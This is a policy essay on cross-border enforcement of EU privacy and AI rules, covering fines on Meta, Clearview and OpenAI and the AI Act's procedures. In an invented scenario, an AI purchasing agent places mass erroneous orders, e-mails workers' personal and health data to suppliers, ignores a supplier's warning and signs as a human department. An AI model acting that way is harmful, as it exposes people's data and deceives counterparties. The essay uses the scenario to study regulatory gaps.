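Much of the money regulators have imposed in GDPR fines has not been collected. PPC Land quotes a finding by noyb, a campaign group led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of its fines on large companies. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) cites the consultancy Alliance Risk, which put all GDPR fines since 2018 at €7.1 billion and said that courts had annulled or companies were contesting about €2.8 billion of that, or nearly 40%. The true share may be higher. *An export-control order in June exposed the real problem*, an opinion post, reports more than €2.8 billion in uncollected Irish fines against Meta and nearly €900 million against TikTok, which both companies are fighting in court. Those fines alone would exceed Alliance Risk's €2.8 billion.

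In March 2026 a Luxembourg court confirmed that Amazon had broken the law but annulled its €746 million fine. The EU's highest court requires authorities to assess whether a company was negligent before fining it, and the authority had not done so.

### The argument about Ireland

Google, Meta, Apple and many other technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads on most of the largest cases. Its critics, especially the privacy group noyb, accuse it of hardly enforcing the GDPR against American technology companies. They point to uncollected fines, slow cases, and the September 2025 appointment of Niamh Sweeney, who had spent nearly eight years at Meta, as one of its three commissioners.

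The DPC has responded to its critics. Companies can appeal against its fines, and it cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it, so a low collection rate mostly reflects the speed of the courts. Helen Dixon, who led the DPC until 2024, pointed out in 2023 that it had issued about two thirds of all fines in Europe the year before. The DPC has also argued that the Board oversteps its role when it tells an independent authority what to investigate.

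The first answer is largely right. The second is weaker, because in the WhatsApp case the DPC had proposed at most €50 million and the rest of the fine came from other regulators' objections. The third failed in court. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, noyb filed a complaint about Meta's handling of sensitive data. The Board later instructed the DPC to investigate further, the DPC challenged the instruction, and in January 2025 the EU's General Court sided with the Board. The DPC then had to investigate a part of the complaint it had never examined, more than six and a half years after noyb filed it.

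In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €825 million because automated systems had deactivated drivers' accounts without properly informing the drivers (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*). The fine was the second largest in the GDPR's history. The Dutch authority led the case, rather than the Irish one, because Uber's European head office is in Amsterdam. This is the closest the one-stop-shop has come to an agent case, because software made decisions that deprived people in several countries of their income and one national authority dealt with it for all of them. But Uber knew what its systems had done and had staff and money in the Netherlands. In a future case, the company might not know what its agent had done and might have no staff or money in the regulator's country.

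### Clearview: fines that nobody could collect

Clearview AI, an American company, gathers photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. It has no establishment in the EU and therefore no lead authority, so each national authority had to act for its own country. Between 2022 and 2024 the French, Greek, Italian and Dutch authorities fined it a total of €90.5 million, according to CyberInsider. Clearview did not pay, appeal in the EU or stop processing Europeans' data, and noyb accuses it of ignoring the authorities.

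The Dutch authority imposed the largest of these fines, which the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* puts at €30.5 million, along with four orders that carried further penalties if the company did not comply. The authority also found that Clearview had violated the GDPR by not appointing a representative in the EU. PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* reports that Aleid Wolfsen, the authority's chair, then announced that it would examine whether it could fine the managers personally.

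In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview AI in Austria, one of the countries where some GDPR breaches are crimes. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) describes it as a test of whether prosecutors can succeed where administrative fines have not. Prosecutors have powers that data protection authorities lack, and a manager who faces charges in Vienna may at least have to avoid travelling to Europe.

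Clearview has appealed only one European authority's decision, the £7.5 million fine that the UK's data protection authority imposed in 2022. The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company denied monitoring people's behaviour, one of the grounds on which data protection law applies to foreign firms, and warned that an order to delete its data could end its business. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports the campaign group Privacy International's argument that working for foreign police forces does not exempt a company from the law. More than four years after the fine, the parties were still arguing about whether the law applied.

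A lead authority would not have helped much. It could have reduced the waste of four authorities investigating largely the same database, but the fines failed because Clearview had no office, bank account or staff that the authorities could reach. Acting against a customer did work. Sweden's authority fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using Clearview's tool, and the police could not ignore the fine.

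### Italy acts alone on ChatGPT

OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so it had no lead authority under the GDPR. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of the fault from the press and on 30 March temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing the data of people in Italy. It did not need the emergency procedure in Article 66 because there was no lead authority to bypass. OpenAI suspended the service in Italy and offered to cooperate. On 11 April the Garante lifted the ban in return for a list of changes, including an information campaign in the Italian media.

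Up to this point Italy's intervention had been quick and fairly effective. The attempt to punish OpenAI went worse.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI incorporates an Irish subsidiary |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante opens formal proceedings |
| 15 February 2024 | The DPC recognises the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante imposes a €15 million fine and a six-month information campaign |
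| 21 March 2025 | A Rome court suspends the fine on condition that OpenAI provides a guarantee for the full sum |
| 18 March 2026 | The court annuls the decision |

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) examined only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, which was that Italy had lost its competence when OpenAI acquired an Irish establishment. The Garante had tried to respect the one-stop-shop by sending Ireland the continuing infringements and keeping those that had ended before February 2024, such as OpenAI's failure to notify it of the March 2023 breach.

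The court rejected this division. It relied on a 2019 Board opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company sets up its main establishment in the EU before a final decision. The court also reasoned that an authority's competence cannot depend on whether an infringement has ended, because a judge would then have to examine the substance of the case to determine which authority could bring it. Other authorities with open files on OpenAI had already sent them to Dublin.

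Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, find this reasoning unpersuasive. They argue that the judgment explains why Italy lost the case but not how Ireland could have gained it. A lead authority's competence comes from a company's establishment, and the conduct ended before OpenAI had one in the EU. Their best example is the breach notification, which OpenAI had 72 hours to make. That deadline passed on 23 March 2023, one day before OpenAI even incorporated its Irish company. They fear that nobody can now punish what happened around the launch, and they want the EU's Court of Justice to decide the point.

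The court's concern for certainty is reasonable, and the Board's opinion supports it, but Christakis and Monga are right that the result rewards a company for waiting. They apply the court's reasoning to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer that about a dozen European authorities are investigating in parallel because it has no EU establishment. If DeepSeek opened one and had it recognised a month before the first fine, all the pending cases could fall. The Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court when PPC Land reported on the judgment in June 2026. The Italian fine was the only GDPR fine in Europe over the launch of a generative AI service. For now, none survives, as the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) points out.

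The Garante has since bypassed the one-stop-shop. On 14 November 2026 it fined Meta €805 million because the Facebook app for Android had read users' photo galleries without specific consent. The decision rests on Italy's version of the ePrivacy Directive, an EU law on the confidentiality of communications and devices (Wraight, 2026, *Italy's Garante fines Meta €805m over Facebook access to Android photos*). Meta argued that the Irish authority had jurisdiction, and the Garante replied that the ePrivacy rules contain no one-stop-shop.

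The Garante's case against Meta took 16 months from the start of the investigation, half as long as the WhatsApp inquiry, and the Garante did the technical analysis itself. Scott (2026), in *Italy's €805M Penalty Against Meta Platforms*, calls the decision a template for other national regulators. Meta intends to appeal, so it is too early to say that the template works. The order also applies only in Italy, where it protects about 20 million Android users, so users in France or Poland get no protection from it.

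### Deadlines from April 2027

EU legislators have tried to speed up cross-border cases with the GDPR procedural regulation, Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*, attributes the regulation to differences between national procedures that had hindered the one-stop-shop. One authority might accept an e-mail as a valid complaint while another required a form, and authorities might differ on when a company could see the file.

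The regulation harmonises what a complaint must contain and how quickly an authority must pass it to the lead authority. Under its time limits, simple investigations should take no more than 12 months and others 15, according to Mondaq's *Looking forward to GDPR enforcement*, and the lead authority can extend the 15-month limit, by up to a year in complex cases. Authorities may close a complaint early if the company has stopped the infringement, though the complainant can object.

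The new time limits are loose. The WhatsApp inquiry took 24 months to produce a draft, so it would probably have met them with an extension. The regulation also covers only cases that people lodge or authorities open after 2 April 2027, according to Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*. It does not cover purely domestic cases.

PPC Land reported in April 2025 that the draft would create about ten types of procedure and slow enforcement further. Whether or not that happens, the regulation mainly changes how authorities handle cases. It does not give them more staff, speed up the courts where companies contest penalties, or help anyone collect fines from a company like Clearview.

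### The AI Act without a lead authority

Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act has no lead authority for cases outside the AI Office's exclusive remit. It relies instead on a procedure from product safety law. If a national authority finds that a risky AI system breaks the rules and the problem reaches beyond its borders, it informs the Commission and the other member states. If the company does not correct the system, the authority can immediately restrict it on the national market or withdraw it. The Commission and the other member states then have three months to object. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and every other authority must take similar steps on its own market. If somebody does, the Commission decides within six months.

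| | GDPR, cross-border case | AI Act, system outside the AI Office's remit |
|---|---|---|
| Who investigates the company | The lead authority; others in local or urgent cases | Any authority on whose market the system is |
| When the others are consulted | Before the decision | After the first national measure |
| Who settles disputes | The Board, with binding effect | The Commission, if somebody objects to a measure |
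| Deadline for the investigation | 12 or 15 months, extendable, from April 2027 | None |
| Fines | One decision for the whole EU | Each member state separately |
| A complainant who gets no answer | Can take the authority to court | Has no such right under the Act |

The AI Act's order of steps suits agents. Under the GDPR, an ordinary case needs a draft decision, four weeks for objections and perhaps a ruling from the Board before anything binds the company. Under the AI Act, the Italian authority could stop the Danish start-up's customer service agent in Italy first, and the other authorities could dispute the decision afterwards. The start-up could not end the Italian case by moving its headquarters to Dublin, and no single authority could hold up the others' cases. The AI Act therefore avoids the two main failures that the GDPR's critics blame on the one-stop-shop.

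The AI Act leaves penalties and much of the procedure to national law, so it reproduces the national differences that the GDPR procedural regulation had to repair after seven years. No comparable regulation is planned for AI authorities. *EU AI Act enforcement* (LexisNexis, March 2026) reported that member states were struggling to organise cooperation between regulators across sectors and borders, with no easy solution in sight. The Act also requires non-EU providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative in the EU. Clearview ignored a similar duty under the GDPR. If a provider does the same, authorities can still act against the people who use the system in the EU, as Sweden did with its police. The Act's duties for deployers make this easier, although as of December 2026 most deployers have very few.

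Having no lead authority creates some new problems. Germany, Italy and Denmark may each ask the start-up for the same documents, reach different conclusions and impose three fines. The Act tells authorities to take earlier fines for the same infringement into account, and EU law forbids punishing somebody twice for the same offence, but a company has to raise these points separately in each country. A large provider can afford to do this, but a start-up with fifteen employees may withdraw from two of the three markets instead.

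The opposite risk, that no authority acts, is probably greater for agents. Suppose the customer service agent gives wrong advice to a few hundred people in each of the three countries. Each authority would receive few complaints and might reasonably expect another to take the case, and the AI Act does not specify which one should. Under the GDPR, one authority would at least be responsible for the case. The Board could order a reluctant lead authority to investigate, as it did with Ireland, and a complainant could sue an authority that did nothing. The complaint that noyb filed in 2018 survived nearly seven years of Irish reluctance only because the GDPR provides for both. The Board's counterpart under the AI Act can only advise and coordinate, as Marcelin notes.

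The GDPR's enforcement procedures can fill part of this gap, because the rejected applicant's file and the customers' questions are personal data. They will do little for the unpaid suppliers in the invoice example, because most of those suppliers are companies and the GDPR protects only individuals.

The Rome judgment may also matter where the AI Act gives one authority exclusive supervision. If an American model developer buys the Danish start-up while the Italian authority is investigating it, supervision of the start-up passes to the AI Office. The start-up's lawyer could then argue, as OpenAI did, that only a final decision settles which authority is competent, so the Italian case must go to Brussels. The AI Office could at least take over a case about earlier conduct more easily than Ireland could, since it can act on a system wherever in the EU its provider is established. But its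 four-month deadline for answering a national authority's request would not apply to a case transferred this way, and the Italian inspectors could lose a year of work a week before they planned to finish.

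## A worked cross-border incident and what authorities would need

The incident in this section is invented. The companies do not exist, but the authorities, laws and deadlines are those of December 2026.

A software firm in Vilnius, Lithuania, with 80 employees sells a purchasing agent that it built on an American developer's model. About 400 companies in eleven EU countries use it, 30 of them in Italy and none in Ireland. One customer is a machine maker in Nuremberg, Germany. Its purchasing department uses the agent to buy safety boots for all the company's plants, including those in Italy and Ireland.

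| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Friday 15 January 2027, 18:05 | An update to the warehouse software swaps two columns in the stock file. The agent reads the stock of boots as zero and starts ordering. |
| Saturday, 11:40 | A supplier in Cork asks why her order came with a list of home addresses. Only the agent reads that mailbox. It thanks her and repeats the order. |
| Sunday, 20:00 | A manufacturer in Barletta, in southern Italy, puts on a night shift for an order worth €310,000. |
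| Monday, 8:10 | A buyer in Nuremberg opens the order list. At 8:35 she switches the agent off. |

In 62 hours the agent has placed 1,140 orders worth €3.9 million with 46 suppliers in Italy and Ireland. It attached a spreadsheet with the names, addresses and shoe sizes of 6,200 workers in those two countries to speed up the made-to-measure orders. The spreadsheet also mentions orthopaedic insoles for 380 of them.

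### Monday to Thursday: who hears about it

The buyer has already ended the incident by Monday, so the authorities don't need to stop anything. They still need to know why it happened, because 399 other companies run the same agent.

Several laws require reports. The machine maker learned of the incident at 8:10 on Monday, and the Vilnius firm learned of it at 9:30, when its customer called.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | First report | Later reports |
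|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Machine maker | Bavarian data protection office | Thursday 8:10 | In stages |
| NIS2 | Machine maker | Germany's Federal Office for Information Security | Tuesday 8:10 | Thursday 8:10; final report about 21 February |
| NIS2 | Software firm | Lithuania's National Cyber Security Centre | Tuesday 9:30 | Thursday 9:30; final report about 21 February |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Software firm | Lithuanian cybersecurity team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Tuesday 9:30 | Thursday 9:30; final report about 21 February |
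| AI Act | Nobody, because the agent is not high-risk | – | – | – |

Only the GDPR report is certain. NIS2 covers events that compromise the confidentiality of data, even without an attack, but only if the losses are serious enough. A report under the Cyber Resilience Act is less certain still, because the Act applies to products and may not cover the Vilnius firm's agent if it runs as a web service with nothing for customers to install. Under the GDPR, the company must also inform the workers themselves if the risk to them is high, as it probably is for those with insoles, because information about insoles is health data.

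So by Thursday morning up to four offices have a report, and none of them supervises AI in Germany or Lithuania. The AI Act requires member states to help their AI authorities coordinate with other regulators. But Article 74(10) of the European Union text limits this to matters relevant to the high-risk systems on the Act's list, which does not cover boots.

Italy is the exception only because its government gave two roles to one agency. The National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) is the Italian AI market surveillance authority and also houses the national cybersecurity response team. NIS2 requires the Lithuanian centre to inform other affected countries, so a message about the leaked list should reach ACN within days. On Wednesday the manufacturer in Barletta also complains to ACN, because the machine maker refuses to pay for the boots. If the staff handling the two reports talk to each other,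 ACN is the first authority to see that this is an AI case.

A better form would help the others. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point, run by ENISA, for reports under several EU laws, including the GDPR and NIS2 but not the AI Act. Adding the AI Act and one question on whether an AI system acted without a person's approval would take very little work. Privacy groups could fairly object to the rest of the proposal, which would give companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report data breaches and drop the duty to notify authorities of less risky ones.

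Two older networks handle cross-border warnings well. National authorities sent 4,137 alerts in 2024, then a record, through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products. The general market surveillance regulation (consolidated version, EUR-Lex, 2024) connects AI authorities to the same system for serious risks. But a Safety Gate alert follows an authority's measure and describes the product by brand, photograph and batch number. In January no authority has taken any measure, and the Vilnius firm updates its agent about once a week.

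The EU's network of cybersecurity response teams works earlier in a case. Its members share technical details before anyone knows who is responsible, as they did in December 2021 over Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program. This is much closer to what an agent incident needs, but the teams look for attackers and vulnerabilities, not errors like a swapped column.

### Outsiders and near misses

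The supplier in Cork noticed the problem 44 hours before the buyer did. Nugteren wants the AI Office and the member states to let users, researchers and civil society groups submit substantiated notices of suspected incidents between agents, because these patterns are often easier to see from outside. A similar channel for single agents would have helped the supplier, but only if someone had been on duty on a Saturday. NIS2 requires cybersecurity teams to be reachable at all times. The AI Act doesn't require this of market surveillance authorities, and weekend shifts are expensive for an office with three people. It would be cheaper to require every e-mail from an agent to include the telephone number of a person who can switch it off.

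If the agent had misread a stock file in the same way at a Danish customer in November, and a buyer there had cancelled the orders before any supplier saw them, nobody would have had to report the error. Arnold and Llerena proposed making model developers report control failures that did no damage. Their argument is at least as strong here, because one short report in November could have led the firm to add a check before January.

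*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* studies reporting in nine American industries and finds that few schemes support both learning and punishment. People do not volunteer their mistakes to an office that can fine them. The US aviation regulator therefore runs at least eight separate voluntary programmes, for pilots, technicians, air traffic controllers and others. By one estimate, 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the regulator's reporting systems, with staff other than the main reporters filling in details.

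Near misses involving agents would therefore be better reported to ENISA or a national cybersecurity team than to market surveillance authorities, with a rule that the reports cannot be used as evidence for a fine. Five people to read and anonymise the reports would cost about €550,000 a year at German rates. The objection is that agents make small mistakes all day, so a threshold low enough to include the Danish case would also include thousands of misdirected orders for printer paper.

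### Friday: deciding who takes the case

On Friday 22 January ACN writes to the Bundesnetzagentur, which supervises the machine maker as deployer, and to the Lithuanian communications regulator, which supervises the software firm as provider. ACN can also act itself, because the agent is on sale in Italy. Nobody sells or runs the agent in Ireland, so whichever of the 15 Irish bodies receives the supplier's complaint has almost no one to supervise. The Bavarian office leads on the data breach, with the Italian and Irish data protection authorities as partners.

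Four parties could be at fault. The maker of the warehouse software swapped the columns, but the AI Act does not cover it. The Vilnius firm built an agent that did not check a sudden stock of zero. The machine maker let the agent attach personnel files to e-mails, and the American provider's model selected that action. Each of the three AI authorities could start by investigating a different party and ask for the same log.

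Marcelin notes that researchers expect uneven enforcement from a system this decentralised. A temporary lead authority would be a modest remedy. Within a few days, the authorities concerned would choose one, normally the one nearest the logs, to collect evidence for all of them for perhaps three months. Each would keep its power to restrict the agent in its own country. Nobody seems to have proposed exactly this for the AI Act. Nugteren comes closest, asking the Commission to set criteria for coordinated investigations and clarify the AI Office's role when an incident spans several jurisdictions.

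Consumer law already has a similar arrangement. Under *Regulation (EU) 2017/2394* (2017), which governs cooperation between consumer protection authorities, a coordinator leads joint action against practices that affect many countries. The Norwegian consumer authority led the action against Airbnb. Airbnb changed its price display in July 2019, a year after the authorities publicly called on it to do so. A year is slow for dealing with an AI agent, but one negotiation covered the whole market.

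Three investigators working for three months would cost the lead authority a little over €80,000 at German rates, and less at Lithuanian ones. A real objection is that this cost would fall repeatedly on the countries that export software. The GDPR's experience with Ireland has also made other states wary of lead authorities. The time limit would address most of that second concern, because Lithuania would lose the lead role if it did nothing for three months.

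### Weeks two to five: the log

ACN's formal way to get the log is to request mutual assistance. Under Article 22 of the European Union's 2019 regulation, an authority that cannot finish an investigation for lack of information, despite "all appropriate efforts" to get it, can send a reasoned request to an authority in another country. The requested authority must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days. It may refuse if the applicant authority has not shown why it needs the information, or if answering would seriously disrupt its own work. An office with two or three people working on AI could easily invoke the second ground.

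Thirty days is also too long to answer a request. Suppose the Vilnius firm and the American developer both delete their records after 30 days, a normal setting in 2025. The entries for the weekend would disappear between 14 and 17 February. If ACN sends its request on 22 January, the Lithuanian regulator has until 21 February to answer, so it could reply on time but after the records had been deleted.

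The procedure causes the delay. The Lithuanian regulator could visit the firm on 25 January and copy the log under its own powers, so a telephone call from Rome might be enough. But the consumer regulation also allows 30 days, so a month seems to be the usual EU standard for fast cooperation between authorities.

An order to preserve data, like the one the AI Office can issue for the systems it supervises, would solve this problem. Extending that power to national authorities would take one sentence in the next amendment. Since August 2026, the EU's e-evidence regulation has given prosecutors a stronger tool. They can directly order a service provider in another member state to preserve data for 60 days, and can obtain orders requiring the provider to hand it over within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. The regulation covers only criminal cases and is too new to judge.

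If each of the 400 customers' agents takes 2,000 actions a day and each action leaves ten kilobytes of log, the firm stores about 8 gigabytes a day, or 3 terabytes a year, for which cloud providers charge well under €100 a month. Privacy is a stronger objection than storage cost. The log contains the list of 6,200 workers, so preserving it means keeping the leaked data for longer. Limiting the order to 60 days and giving only investigators access would reduce the harm but not remove it.

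Once the Lithuanian regulator has a copy, it can share it with ACN and the Bundesnetzagentur. Sharing it with the Bavarian data protection office is more awkward, because that office wants it for a different law. A 2026 regulation on unfair trading practices in the food supply chain contains the usual compromise. It lets authorities exchange confidential information and use it in evidence, but only to enforce the rules on those practices and only on the subject for which the other authority collected it. The AI Omnibus similarly limits the use of information that the AI Office collects under Article 75a to the purposes of the AI Act.

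A shared case file for agent incidents would therefore need a legal basis that covers at least three laws. Market surveillance authorities already record inspections in a common database, so software would be the smaller part of the cost. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the rest. Companies will object that giving more offices access makes prices and customer names more likely to leak. The objection is reasonable, but companies may already have to e-mail the same log to three or four offices.

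### Weeks six to forty: ordering a correction

ACN can use Article 79, the AI Act's procedure for systems that present a risk, only because the leaked list affects a fundamental right, the protection of personal data. As with the invoice agent, the suppliers' losses do not count as a risk under that procedure, and ACN has few rules to check the agent against.

When an authority tells the others about a national restriction, it has to choose from four kinds of non-compliance, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79* lists:

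- a banned practice
- a high-risk system that fails its requirements
- faults in the technical standards
- a breach of the transparency duties in Article 50

Only the last of these could apply. A sales clerk in Barletta exchanged nine e-mails with the agent, which signed them "Purchasing, Nuremberg". Nugteren reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 confirm that agents fall under Article 50. If a provider cannot reliably tell whether its agent will deal with a person, the agent must disclose that it is artificial wherever it is likely to be dealing with one.

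Suppose ACN finishes its evaluation on 5 March, which would be quick. The firm gets ten working days to respond and then at most 15 working days to correct the agent, so the period ends in mid-April, three months after the weekend. If the firm has done nothing by then, ACN must restrict the agent in Italy, and the Commission and the other states have until mid-July to object. If any of them objects, the Commission has until mid-October to decide whether the measure is justified, according to the European Commission's *Article 81*. For banned practices, the limits are shorter, at 30 days for objections and 60 days for the decision.

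This process will only get ACN a notice at the bottom of the agent's e-mails saying that an AI system wrote them. The notice will not prevent the agent from misreading a stock file and ordering boots throughout a weekend.

Article 82 of the AI Act lets an authority act against a system that complies with the rules but is still dangerous, but only if the system is high-risk. Data protection law is more useful here because the Bavarian office can forbid the machine maker to give the agent access to personnel files, and can do so in the first week. That order would not compensate the boot manufacturer, which will have to sue for its €310,000.

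The firm itself probably corrects the fault by Wednesday 20 January, because 399 customers are asking about it. The correction is the best outcome for the customers, but it replaces the version that failed, and the duty to leave a system unaltered after a serious incident does not apply to this agent.

Treating powerful agents as high-risk whatever their field is the remedy that would change the most. Nugteren discusses two versions. The Future Society, a non-profit, argues that autonomous action and tool use may justify adding agents to the high-risk list. Yousefi and colleagues propose a "Risk Jump", in which a high degree of autonomy automatically triggers the classification. Nugteren accepts the principle but thinks autonomy should not be a yes-or-no test, because an agent that queries a search engine differs from one with access to a bank account.

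For the boots, this would require logging, incident reports and human oversight, and give authorities most of their stronger powers. It would also put the full set of duties on a firm with 80 employees. In 2021 the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system, plus a few thousand for verification. Many companies think the real cost is far higher.

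The Commission also cannot add corporate purchasing to the list by itself under Article 7, although Nugteren suggests it could extend the list that way. Article 7 allows new uses only within the eight listed areas, such as hiring or education, and corporate purchasing is not one of them. Parliament and governments would have to change the law, a few months after they postponed the high-risk rules.

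### Outside help for the investigators

The three authorities also need people who can work out why the model attached the list. The Act provides for several kinds of support, some much closer to ready than others.

| Tool | Open to this case | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual assistance | Yes | In force for products since 2021; no AI case known |
| Risk procedure (Article 79) | Yes, for the data leak | In force since August; no national measure known |
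| Commission review (Article 81) | Only after an objection | In force; unused as far as is known |
| Group of market surveillance authorities | Yes | Meeting |
| Scientific panel (Articles 68 and 69) | Yes, if the AI Office agrees | Appointed and meeting; no national request known |
| Joint investigation (Article 74(11)) | No, high-risk only | No system qualifies yet |
| EU testing facility (Article 84) | No | No AI facility known |

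The group of authorities is the most promising of these for an ordinary case. Malta's data protection commissioner (IDPC, 2026) describes the group's June meeting at ACN's headquarters in Rome, where regulators from across the EU compared progress and discussed common tools for evaluating AI systems. The officials dealing with the boots may have met there. But the AI Office's *MS nominations for Phase III AI Board Subgroups*, a letter to governments, limits these meetings to market surveillance authorities and the Commission. The Bavarian data protection office and the Lithuanian cybersecurity centre, which hold most of the reports, may therefore not be able to attend.

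A joint investigation would suit this case well, but Article 74(11) of the AI Act does not cover it. The article, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lets authorities and the Commission propose joint activities on categories of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in two or more member states, and the AI Office coordinates them. A purchasing agent will not qualify even after December 2027. Authorities can still agree on joint work under the general product rules, but no one is assigned to coordinate it.

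The scientific panel can assist with every kind of AI system. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires the Lithuanian regulator to explain why it needs the experts and why the request is proportionate. The AI Office decides within two weeks of considering the request complete, taking into account how busy the panel is. If it agrees, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors. The panel's remit includes cross-border market surveillance, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

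The panel may offer a way round one of the Act's gaps. A national authority cannot use Article 75(3) to get information about the model behind an agent that is not high-risk. But the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) points out that a rapporteur can ask the Commission to demand documents from a model developer if a third of the members agree, and this power seems to extend to tasks that the panel takes on for national authorities. The regulator would see only the experts' conclusions, and it would have to persuade at least twenty members that a case about safety boots deserves their attention.

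Member states may have to pay for help from the panel, and the amended Article 69(2) ties the fee to what the Commission pays the experts. If the Commission pays its customary rate of about €450 a day, three experts working ten days each would cost €13,500, which is a small sum. The limit is the size of the panel, because 60 people with other jobs cannot help 27 countries with many cases at once.

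Article 84 requires the Commission to designate at least one testing support structure for AI. According to EuroAccess, a funding database, these laboratories would test products for market surveillance authorities, the AI Office and the Commission, and develop new testing techniques, but would not work for companies. Ideal-ist's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* lists a €1.5 million call, closed in May 2024, for a pilot to produce testing tools, training for inspectors and a plan for a permanent facility. By contrast, according to the European Commission's *Testing and experimentation facilities*, the EU and national governments have put more than €220 million into facilities that mainly help developers bring AI products to market.

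Other sectors suggest that AI will wait some time for an official testing laboratory. The general law on testing facilities dates from 2019, but applications to run those for protective equipment, pyrotechnics and explosives closed only on 16 October 2026, according to the European Commission's *Personal protective equipment (PPE) and Pyrotechnic Articles and Explosives for Civil Uses*. The EU may therefore have an official laboratory for protective equipment, including the safety boots the agent ordered, before it has one for AI agents.

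Pooled technical staff would be quicker to arrange. Twelve engineers who move from case to case would cost about €1.3 million a year at German rates, or €49,000 per member state. At present, Article 75a(7) lets the AI Office borrow experts and investigative teams from national authorities, if they agree, but no article lets the Lithuanian regulator borrow anyone from Brussels. The Commission is also buying expertise. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) describes a contract in six lots, five of them about systemic risks such as chemical and biological weapons. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted action plan on cybersecurity and artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a plan of 7 July 2026 that provides for a European evaluation capacity. Neither the contract nor the evaluation capacity seems likely to help with a case about boots.

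Governments would object that a pool would take the few engineers they have managed to hire, and that big states would use it most. A pool that hires its own people and charges per case, as the scientific panel may, would avoid both problems, although the fees might deter poorer authorities from using it.

### Beyond the EU's border

Suppose the agent also sent the list to a boot supplier in Manchester. The machine maker can ask the supplier to delete the file, and the Bavarian office can ask Britain's data protection authority to check. The British authority may help, but it no longer sits on the board whose decisions bind EU authorities, and nothing obliges it to answer within a fixed time. Britain also has no general AI regulator to receive a warning about the agent. Its AI Security Institute tests models but does not enforce rules. The trade agreement between the EU and Britain allows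 Safety Gate and the British product safety database to exchange alerts, but this exchange does not seem to have started. Canada has had an arrangement with the Commission for exchanging product alerts since 2018.

As a customer of the American model developer, the Vilnius firm can download whatever records the developer still holds for its account, and the Lithuanian regulator can order the firm to do so. This is probably the quickest route, and it needs no treaty. For information about the model itself, the regulator can write to the EU representative that a foreign developer must appoint under Article 54. The representative must cooperate with national authorities on reasoned request, including when the model is part of somebody else's system, but the article sets no deadline.

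Official channels exist for harder cases. The US SAFE WEB Act lets the Federal Trade Commission share evidence with foreign agencies and investigate on their behalf if the conduct is similar to something US consumer law forbids. The Act was extended in 2020 and expires in September 2027. If the leak were a crime, a Lithuanian prosecutor could use the 24-hour contact points set up under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime to ask that data in the US be preserved for at least 60 days. An AI inspector investigating a badly designed agent has no equivalent channel.

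Harm can also cross the border in the other direction. If the Vilnius firm had a customer in Ohio whose agent ordered far too many boots, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might want the log from Lithuania. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, a national authority may pass confidential information to a regulator outside the EU only if the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement, and there seems to be none with the United States for AI enforcement. The FTC could still write to the firm, which would probably answer to keep its American customers.
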